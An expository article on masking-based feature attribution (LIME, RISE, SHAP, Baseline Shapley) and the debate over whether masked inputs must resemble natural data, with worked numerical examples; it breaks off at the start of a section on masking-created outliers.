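# Feature attribution by masking inputs, and whether the masked inputs must resemble natural data

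## How masking an input gives each feature a score

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution to that output. These parts, called features, can be columns in a table, patches of an image or words in a sentence. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" get positive scores, "no fatigue" gets a negative one, and a doctor can check those scores against what she knows about flu.

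Many attribution methods mask a feature, either by removing it from the input or by replacing it with something meant to carry no information, and record how the output changes. Masking requires only black-box access to the model, meaning the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs, so the same procedure works on a decision tree, a neural network, or a commercial system whose owner doesn't publish how it works. However, a masked input is often unlike anything in the model's training data, and researchers disagree about whether that invalidates the explanation.

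In an early demonstration, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability that an image network assigned to the correct class at each position. With a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network located the object or relied on the surrounding scene, and they concluded that it located the object in their test images.

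Masking can also reveal that a model's correct predictions depend on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The scores for one post showed that the prediction depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

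### Why a model needs a value function

A trained model is a function with a fixed list of arguments. If a lender's model computes a credit score f(age, income, debt), it cannot compute a score from age and income alone. Leaving the debt field blank produces an error. Entering zero produces the score of an applicant with no debts, not one whose debts are unknown. Image models have the same problem because every pixel must have a colour, and blacking out a pixel still gives it one.

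This problem arises even in very simple models. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, consider a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. The obvious score for feature i, its own term βᵢxᵢ, implicitly compares the feature's actual value with zero, which is an odd comparison for a feature such as a person's height.

One solution is to train a separate model for every subset of features, so that no model lacks an input. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, did this for a data set on drug use with ten yes-or-no features, which required 1,024 models. Retraining is laborious, and a model trained without the income column will rely on whatever correlates with income, so the analyst ends up comparing many models instead of explaining one.

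The usual solution is a value function v(S), which assigns the model an output when only the features in a set S count as known. Such a set is called a "coalition", a term from cooperative game theory, from which much of this field borrows. In that theory, v(S) might be the profit a company makes on a day when only the employees in S work. Unlike those profits, which exist whether or not anyone studies them, a model's v has to be constructed, which is why Chen and colleagues head a section "Machine learning models are not coalitional games".

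Three constructions dominate. Write x for the input under explanation, S for the known features and R for the rest. Baseline replacement fills the masked features with fixed reference values b, such as zeros, black pixels or averages:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

Marginal replacement fills them with values drawn from the data without regard to the known features, and averages the resulting outputs:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

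Conditional replacement draws the values from the data given the known features, and again averages:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | X_S = x_S)

Here E stands for an average and p for the distribution of the data. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats all three as the same averaging operation with different distributions. For baseline replacement, the distribution puts all its probability on a single point.

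Marginal replacement, which some papers call "interventional" or "off-manifold", is easy to carry out. The analyst takes a row from the training table, copies its R columns into x, runs the model, and repeats with other rows. For conditional replacement, also called "observational" or "on-manifold", the analyst can use only rows that match x on every column in S, and these quickly become scarce. When the columns hold continuous measurements, there may be no other row that matches x on even one of them. The analyst then has to estimate the conditional distribution, for instance with a generative model, and the estimate adds its own errors.

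In baseline replacement, the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. They explain its prediction for a man using an all-zeros baseline. Gender gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the model's coefficients are adjusted so that every prediction stays the same. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the average gender is half female and half male, a value found in no row of the data.

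### Three choices behind each method

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that three choices specify each of 26 published methods: how to remove features, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the effects. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. The output is usually the probability or score of one class on one input, but an analyst can also examine the model's error on that input or over a whole data set. The effects need summarising because v has a value for every coalition, which is too many numbers to present.

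Leave-one-out has the plainest summary. With N for the set of all features, the score of feature i is the drop in output when i alone is missing:

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Zeiler and Fergus cover one patch of an image at a time with a grey square, which is leave-one-out with image patches as features. Leave-one-out needs only one masked input per feature. However, if two features carry the same information, masking either one alone changes the output little, so both can score near zero even though masking them together would change it a lot.

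LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. It fits a small linear model to the behaviour of the large one near x. For a photograph, the steps are as follows:

1. Split the image into contiguous patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random subset of the patches greyed out, and run the model on every copy.
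3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the analyst sets.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that may use at most K patches. Its coefficients are the scores.

For text, the method masks words instead of patches. Using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a limit that more sampling cannot remove. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the label, because sepia tone is a property of the whole image.

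Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks too, but without a regression. They multiply the image by a mask M that dims some pixels to black, and they score a pixel by the average output over the masks that keep it:

score of pixel i = E[ f(x ⊙ M), given that M keeps i ]

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a coarse grid, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently can cause spurious changes in a network's output, much as adversarial noise does, and it leaves far more possible masks to sample from. In one of their examples, a network reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the score map showed that the "cow" label came from the one black sheep.

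SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value as each feature's score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP with conditional replacement in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For practical use, they proposed marginal replacement as an approximation that assumes features are independent, and it became the default in the SHAP software. Much of the later argument about masking arose from this difference between the definition and the default.

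| Method | How it removes features | Output it examines | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (Zeiler and Fergus) | Fixed value, such as a grey square | Prediction for one input | Drop when one feature is missing |
| LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues) | Grey patches for images; random replacement values for tables | Prediction for one input | Coefficients of a weighted linear model |
| RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues) | Black pixels | Prediction for one input | Average output when the feature is present |
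| SHAP (Lundberg and Lee) | Conditional by definition, marginal by default | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Put the features in a random order and add them to the empty coalition one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the amount by which v changes when it joins. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n features this comes to

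φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The appeal of this formula is that it is the only one with four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the output with everything known and the output with nothing known.
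- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee applied the uniqueness result to model explanation, using a slightly different set of properties. One property, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's score must not decrease. They concluded that additive methods whose scores differ from the Shapley values violate either consistency or the requirement that the scores add up to the output.

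This result is weaker than it may sound, because the axioms determine how to summarise a given v but not which v to use. Researchers had cited the same uniqueness theorem to justify quite different attributions. Since those attributions disagree, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the theorem meaningless as a reason for preferring any of them.

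A small example shows both halves of this. Take a model with two features, f = 2a + b + ab, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Baseline replacement gives four values:

- nothing known: f(0, 0) = 0
- only a known: f(1, 0) = 2
- only b known: f(0, 1) = 1
- both known: f(1, 1) = 4

Features a and b can be added in two orders. If a comes first, it contributes 2 − 0 = 2, and if it comes second, it contributes 4 − 1 = 3, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. For b, the contributions are 1 and 2, which average to 1.5. The two scores add up to 4, the whole change in output.

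Leave-one-out gives a the score 4 − 1 = 3 and b the score 4 − 2 = 2. These add up to 5, but the total to be explained is only 4. The extra 1 comes from the term ab, which vanishes when either feature is removed, so leave-one-out counts it in full in both scores. The Shapley value gives half of it to each feature.

Suppose that in the real data a and b always agree, with half the rows (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1). When only a is known, marginal replacement draws b as 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever a is, so v = (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Conditional replacement always draws b = 1 when a = 1, so v = 4. The other entries are calculated the same way.

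| Replacement | Nothing known | Only a | Only b | Both | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Marginal | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same model, input and summary, and the scores in every row satisfy all four axioms. Yet a scores higher than b in two of the rows and ties with it in the last. Both results make sense. The scores tie because, in these data, anyone who knows a already knows b, so the two are equally informative about the output. They differ in the other rows because the formula for f gives a the larger coefficient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. They add that marginal and conditional replacement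 agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in practice.

### The cost of all those coalitions

Two features gave four coalitions to evaluate, but n features give 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten features, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. Marginal and conditional replacement multiply the number of model runs further, because each v(S) is an average. With twenty features and 100 replacement rows per coalition, an exact calculation would run the model about 100 million times to explain one prediction. This is one practical reason image methods score patches instead of single pixels.

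To reduce the computation, the analyst draws some of the n! possible orders of the features at random, adds the features one by one in each order, and averages each feature's contributions. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error halves each time the number of sampled orders quadruples.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes a less obvious route through regression. It has the same form as LIME: choose scores φᵢ so that φ₀ plus the scores of the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S), across many coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's discovery was that one particular set of weights makes the answer equal the Shapley values exactly:

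weight of S = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has about a seventieth of that. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero. That infinite weight amounts to a constraint: the regression must match those two values perfectly.

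In the two-feature example, the constraints require φ₀ = 0 and φ_a + φ_b = 4. The single-feature coalitions have values 2 and 1, which add up to 3, 1 less than required. The two coalitions carry equal weight, so least squares splits the missing 1 equally between the features, giving 2.5 and 1.5 again.

Fitting the regression to all 2ⁿ coalitions would save no computation, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling feature orders. Faster algorithms exist for particular types of model. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the structure of decision trees to avoid evaluating exponentially many coalitions, but it needs access to the trees themselves, so it doesn't work with black-box access alone.

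A good part of the difference between these methods is how they weight coalitions in the regression. Covert and colleagues proved that LIME's regression, without its complexity penalty, yields leave-one-out scores if only the full coalition and those lacking a single feature receive weight, and Shapley values if the weights are Lundberg and Lee's.

More computing power improves the estimate of the Shapley values for a given v, but it can't correct a poor choice of v. Chen and colleagues therefore treat feature removal and estimation as separate problems, and the dispute over masking is about removal.

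### Inputs that the data would never contain

The natural input distribution is the distribution of real inputs, both those the model was trained on and those it will receive in use. The data manifold is the region of the input space where those inputs lie. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues note that if d hidden factors generate n features with little noise, natural inputs obey n − d constraints and lie on a d-dimensional surface in the n-dimensional space. In the example above, one factor generates two features, the constraint is a = b, and the manifold lies along that line in the plane. An off-distribution input is one that the natural distribution would almost never produce.

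Masking often produces inputs that don't resemble natural data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from a census table that analysts use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Suppose the known features include "marital status = never married", and marginal replacement fills in the relationship column from someone else's row. The new value may well be "husband". No census should contain a never-married husband, but the model still returns a probability for the row, and that probability goes into the average.

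The problem is easy to see in images. The 2020 paper on the data manifold shows a handwritten digit, a scattering of its pixels that are treated as known, and five images in which the remaining pixels come from other digits. Each of the five combines strokes from different digits. A network trained to read digits has not been trained on such images, and its training did not determine what it should output for them.

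Fixed replacement values also produce unnatural inputs. A grey square on a photograph, for example, can add evidence as well as hide it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval region of an image appears on a plain canvas, a classifier may report a balloon. In their experience, starting from a blurred canvas makes such errors less severe because it softens the edges. But Covert and colleagues point out that blurring does not fully remove large, smooth objects such as mountains.

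This matters because a model's outputs on off-distribution inputs can determine which feature scores higher. Return to the data in which a and b always agree, and compare f = 2a + b + ab with a second model, g = a + 2b + ab. Both output 0 on (0, 0) and 4 on (1, 1), so they agree on every natural input. With the baseline (0, 0), however, f scores a at 2.5 and b at 1.5, while g scores a at 1.5 and b at 2.5. These scores differ only because the models' outputs differ on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Conditional replacement gives both features a score of 1 in both models. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that conditional replacement guarantees equal scores for models that agree on the data manifold, whereas baseline and marginal replacement guarantee them only for models that agree everywhere.

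Baseline and marginal replacement detect a real difference between f and g, but no user of either model will ever encounter that difference, so detecting it could be seen as a virtue or a fault. Researchers disagree about whether masked inputs must resemble natural data before the scores count as a sound explanation.

Some researchers think masked inputs need not resemble natural data. They replace features independently of the rest of the input because they want to know how the model's output depends on each feature, and they consider impossible inputs a fair way to test this. Others keep replacements realistic because they think a model's output on an impossible input is poor evidence about its behaviour on possible ones. A third group trains the model, or a substitute that imitates it, on masked examples so that it learns to treat a masked feature as missing rather than as a strange value.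 Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, would rather examine those computations directly, which requires internal access, the ability to read or change the model's weights, activations or gradients.

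## The case for replacing features independently of the rest of the input

Suppose a moving company screens job applicants with a model that approves men more often than women. Whether the company is discriminating depends partly on whether the model uses gender or lifting ability, because under US law the company might defend the use of lifting ability as a business necessity. Correlations can't show which input the model uses, since gender and lifting ability are correlated with each other and with the model's decisions. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposes an experiment. An analyst replaces the gender of every female applicant with a random value, and the model approves as many of these applicants as before. When the analyst randomizes their lifting ability instead, the number approved rises by 20%, which shows that the model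 uses lifting ability and ignores gender.

The method replaces a feature with a random value to break its correlation with the other features, so any change in the output must come from that feature. When Datta and colleagues replace several features at once, they draw the new values together from the data, which preserves the correlations among the replaced features and breaks only their correlations with the features that stay. They need to replace sets because replacing a single feature often has no effect. On census data, more than half of 19,537 people had no single feature whose replacement could change their classification.

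Datta and colleagues also trained four kinds of classifier on the census data and on a survey of arrests, once with a gender column and once without. The correlation between gender and the income predictions of a logistic regression was 0.218 with the column and 0.215 without it. The influence of gender under random replacement was 0.036 with the column and exactly 0 without it. The influence had to be 0 without the column, because a model can't respond to a column it never receives. But the correlation barely changed, so we can learn little from it about what the model uses.

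### Setting an input and observing a feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal justification for independent replacement. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed to the program. The two normally agree, but an analyst can change the numbers without changing the person. Causation among real features may run in any direction. Age affects income, for example, and a disease may cause the symptoms that a model uses to predict it. For the program, only the inputs' effect on the output matters, so the analyst needs no theory of how the real features affect each other.

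The next step uses a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring any. Pearl writes do(X₁ = x₁) for setting X₁. For a program with three inputs, the argument goes as follows:

1. The program computes Y = f(X₁, X₂, X₃), and the analyst wants its average output when X₁ is set to x₁.
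2. Typing in x₁ cuts the input off from whatever normally determines it. The typed number has no effect on X₂ and X₃, so they keep their usual joint distribution, p(x₂, x₃).
3. Averaging the output over that distribution gives E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ f(x₁, x₂, x₃) p(x₂, x₃).
4. Observing X₁ = x₁ in the data would instead be evidence about X₂ and X₃, and the weights in the sum would be p(x₂, x₃ | x₁).

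The same reasoning applies to any set S of known features:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

Replacing features independently of the rest of the input is called marginal replacement. Its supporters think Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP using the conditional distribution, but that their software correctly uses the marginal distribution instead. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

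The argument depends on intervening on the program's inputs, not on the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers interventions on the world. If one real feature affects another, changing the first also has an indirect effect on the output through the second, and marginal replacement omits that effect. If the two are correlated only because of a common cause, intervening on the world gives the same scores as marginal replacement. Janzing and colleagues' argument is therefore about the program, and predicting what would happen if an applicant actually got older requires further causal knowledge. Conditional replacement doesn't supply that knowledge either. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) calls conditional replacement "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective" because it relies on causal assumptions drawn from correlations.

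### A feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The data contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/2. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Replacement | Nothing known | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

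Under conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so adding x₂ first raises v from 1/2 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing. Its contributions of 1/2 and 0 average to 1/4, which is also the score of x₁. Under marginal replacement, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only x₂ is known. Adding x₂ therefore never changes v, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ receives the whole 1/2.

Conditional replacement therefore violates the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that the model's output never depends on. The Shapley value gives zero to any feature that is null in v, but x₂ is not null in the conditional v, because it raises v from 1/2 to 1 even though f does not depend on it. The Shapley formula divides this v correctly, so the violation comes from how the analyst constructed v. Under marginal replacement, any feature that f does not depend on is also null in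 v and therefore scores zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that conditional replacement could mislead a fairness audit. If a company has removed a protected attribute from its model, it may still give that attribute a large score, suggesting that the model uses it. They found the same effect in a linear model of disease progression trained on records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional replacement gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while baseline replacement gave those seven scores of zero.

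Conditional scores can also move in the opposite direction to the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = 100x + y, with data split equally among (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional score of y falls from about 16 to about −8, because in these data y = 1 is a sign that x may be 0. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that high values of y lower the output.

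Janzing and colleagues also report a numerical test, but it is weaker evidence than the examples. They define a feature's true contribution in a linear model as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal scores came closer to this figure than conditional scores did, on both simulated data and smartphone measurements. But the marginal Shapley value for a linear model equals that expression exactly, so the result was certain apart from estimation error. Anyone who thinks x₂ deserves credit for the information it gives about x₁ would also reject this definition of a true contribution.

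### When every row is unique

Sundararajan and Najmi's other objection is about sparse data. Suppose an analyst uses the training table itself as the distribution for conditional replacement, and each value in the row under explanation occurs nowhere else in its column. This is common with continuous measurements. As soon as any one feature is known, the only matching row is the row itself, and v jumps from the average output to f(x). Later features add nothing. In every order, the first feature gets all the credit, and since each of the n features comes first equally often,

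score of each feature = ( f(x) − E[f(X)] ) / n

If a ten-feature model predicts 250 for a patient and 150 on average, every feature scores 10, regardless of whether or how the model uses it. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would give sex, which the model ignores, the same score as body mass index.

The analyst can smooth the data by counting rows as matches when their values are close. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different scores from each, and found no clear way to choose between them. Their objection fully applies only to the raw table. A generative model like the one Frye and colleagues use can avoid giving features equal shares of the attribution, but marginal replacement doesn't need a second model.

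### What the uniqueness of Baseline Shapley proves

Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal is Baseline Shapley, which computes Shapley values with baseline replacement. Since the original uniqueness theorem leaves v open, they apply the dummy, linearity and symmetry axioms to the model itself. Symmetry now requires equal scores for two features that the model treats alike, provided that they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Two further axioms are new:

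- Affine scale invariance: switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves its score unchanged.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature can't lower its score.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies both these axioms and efficiency, which the paper treats as part of the problem's definition. The proof shifts every baseline value to zero, writes the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions, and applies an existing cost-sharing theorem.

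This argument improves on the earlier appeal to uniqueness because the axioms now constrain how f is treated, but it still depends on which axioms one prefers. Replacing demand monotonicity with a proportionality axiom singles out Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley gives scores of 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients scores a little more principled because their 5:1 ratio matches the inputs. They also admit that Baseline Shapley tends to build less realistic inputs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the model on dimmer copies of a photograph, while Baseline Shapley runs it on mixtures of black and original pixels.

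The theorem also takes the baseline as given, and the scores depend heavily on it. For the earlier model f = 2a + b + ab at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives a score of 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b. With the baseline (1, 0), a scores 0 and b scores 2. Both pairs satisfy every axiom. A feature whose value matches the baseline always scores zero, so whoever chooses the baseline can rule out features in advance. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For a rejected loan applicant, they would choose a baseline with the same age as hers, so that only things she can change get nonzero scores.

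When there is no obvious baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing many from the data and averaging the scores, which amounts to marginal replacement. Averaging preserves the dummy, linearity and monotonicity axioms but can break symmetry. Take f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of rows and x₂ is 2 in 10%, then at the input (2, 2), x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average, which seems right if that is what the scores are meant to explain.

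Some analysts also draw the masked features separately from one another, which breaks the correlations among them and produces even more impossible rows. Yet the analysts in a study for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest, perhaps because its logic is simple.

### The extrapolation objection

The main objection to independent replacement is that it makes models extrapolate, or predict in regions where they had no training data. Sarpong and Commey write that a model's behaviour on such inputs "is extrapolation, not interpretation". Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against permutation importance, a close relative of marginal replacement. It shuffles one column of a table and records how much the model's error rises. They point out that if a model uses both pregnancy and gender, testing the importance of pregnancy this way evaluates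 the model on pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch's main experiment uses an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus slight noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, x₆ has a weight of 0, and x₇ to x₁₀ have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows and repeated the simulation 50 times. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them by weight for every type of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forests and networks, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models.

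A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but strongly correlated with x₁. The training points lie near the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. In the corners without training points, each tree in a forest can only predict an average of training outcomes from some part of the diagonal, and in some trees x₂ determines which part. The forest's output there therefore varies with x₂, which makes x₂ appear important. Neural networks fail in a different way, with the predictions of 100 networks trained on such data differing from one another far more in the corners than near the diagonal.

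Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, shows the same problem in Shapley values, although he favours marginal replacement. In his example, x₁ follows a normal distribution and x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The outcome is a line that bends at zero:

f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₁₂x₁x₂

A regression, a tree that splits on x₂ first and a tree that never uses x₂ can all fit this line, and they differ only on impossible inputs, such as x₁ = −2 with x₂ = 1. Setting β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1 and β₁₂ = 2 in his formulas gives these scores for the possible input x₁ = −2, x₂ = 0:

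| Model | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, which extends both lines past zero | −3.40 | 0.60 |
| Tree that splits on x₂ first | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Tree that never uses x₂ | −2.80 | 0 |

All three models output −2 here, yet x₂ raises the prediction, lowers it or does nothing, depending on how the model extrapolates.

Extrapolation can also produce absurdly large values. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices, which averaged about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). The model explained about 92% of the variance on test data. But for a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the property-tax feature got a SHAP value of 448, and one of the masked inputs used to compute that value had a predicted price of about −1,000. A random forest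 on the same data was much less affected. This is to be expected, because a forest averages training outcomes and can't predict outside their range, while a product of two features can grow without limit. Regression with interactions, which did worst here, is closely related to the type of model that did best for Hooker and Mentch.

Some of what these papers count as error comes from a disagreement about what "importance" means, not from extrapolation. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature simulation with a different definition of the right answer. Hooker and Mentch rank x₁ and x₃ equally because they have equal weights. Borgonovo and colleagues put the true importance of x₁ at less than a fifth of x₃'s, because x₂ already carries most of the same information as x₁. By their standard, permutation importance is wrong even for the linear model, which matches the true function almost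 perfectly in the empty corners.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of the objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on natural data that the model's output on x did not already rule out. For functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, marginal SHAP values are informative when the data fill the whole space. When all the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and the functions average zero, the scores are completely uninformative, because any scores are compatible with any predictions on the diagonal, given suitable outputs off it. But unnatural inputs aren't the only cause of uninformative scores, since the same result holds for decision trees of unlimited depth even when the data fill the space.

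### A strange input still tests the model

Defenders of independent replacement can accept all these results. The forest in Hooker and Mentch's smaller simulation really does depend on x₂, since its output in the corners changes when x₂ changes. The high score is wrong about the process that generated the data, but it is correct about the forest. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes marginal replacement as true to the model because it "queries the model on any input regardless of plausibility". For the moving company's auditor, that is a strength. If gender has a nonzero marginal score, there must be some input on which changing gender changes the output. A conditional score offers no such proof. (A marginal score of zero doesn't prove the opposite, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.)

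This reply works well for the question of whether a model uses a feature at all, but less well for how much the feature matters to a particular person. The score of 448 accurately describes the Boston regression, but it is almost useless to the owner of a house with a predicted price of 6.0. No one can tell from the score alone how much of it comes from plausible inputs. An analyst can at least plot the model's outputs on the masked inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, and distrust the scores if many of those outputs fall outside the range of real outcomes.

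Rozenfeld proposes a compromise that keeps marginal replacement but restricts which rows it draws from. He tested it on about 680,000 French motor-insurance policies, where a driver's age is closely tied to a rating for past claims. New drivers start at a rating of 100 and need years to approach 50, so ordinary marginal replacement creates 18-year-olds with the record of a careful 50-year-old. Drawing replacements only from drivers of the same age changed the scores for the rating considerably and left those for most other features nearly the same. However, age no longer gets a score, because it never varies within a group. To give it one, Rozenfeld has to assume that age causes the rating and not the reverse. Janzing and colleagues had hoped to avoid relying on this kind of knowledge about the world.

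## The case for keeping masked inputs close to natural data

Conditional replacement never puts a "husband" in the same census row as "never married". The average includes only inputs the model could receive in use, so its outputs on other inputs don't affect the attribution. Frye and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this approach in their paper on the data manifold, call marginal replacement a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem".

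### Models that differ only where there are no data

The earlier models f = 2a + b + ab and g = a + 2b + ab have the same output on every natural input, yet their marginal scores differ. Frye and colleagues show that such pairs are easy to construct. If natural inputs obey a constraint, some expression equals zero on all of them, and adding that expression to a model changes its formula but not its output on any natural input. In the earlier data the constraint is a − b = 0, and g is f − (a − b). Every model therefore has many variants that give the same outputs on natural inputs. The training data provide no basis for choosing between them, so a marginal score depends partly on which one training happened to produce.

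A model's behaviour on unnatural inputs can make marginal scores misleading about sensitive features. Frye and colleagues tested this on census income data covering about 49,000 people and 13 features. They compared two neural networks that had the same test accuracy, about 85%, and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. Averaged over the data, the marginal score for sex was zero in one network but not in the other, although the conditional scores were similar in both.

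The second network hardly responds to the sex column, so someone who favours marginal replacement could defend the zero as correct. But the zero offers little reassurance to the people in the data, who get nearly the same predictions from both networks. Similarly, the predictions of Datta and colleagues' logistic regression remained correlated with gender after they removed the gender column.

The guarantee that conditional scores will match applies only to models that agree on all natural inputs, and 98.5% is not all. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, prove that a difference confined to rare inputs can still change conditional scores a great deal. Suppose the known values occur together in only one row in 10,000. Two models can then agree on 99.99% of rows and differ on every row that the conditional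 average uses. In a census experiment of their own, two networks made the same prediction for over 99% of test rows, but the conditional score for sex was less than half as large in one as in the other. The marginal and baseline scores differed even more. A simulation in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also found conditional scores less sensitive than marginal ones to changes in low-density regions. Conditional replacement therefore reduces the problem considerably but doesn't remove it. (Both papers propose value functions that combine the two approaches.)

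### Outliers created by the masking

Showing that an explanation is wrong is hard because the right one is usually unknown. Frye and colleagues avoided this problem by generating data in which they knew why each unusual row was unusual.

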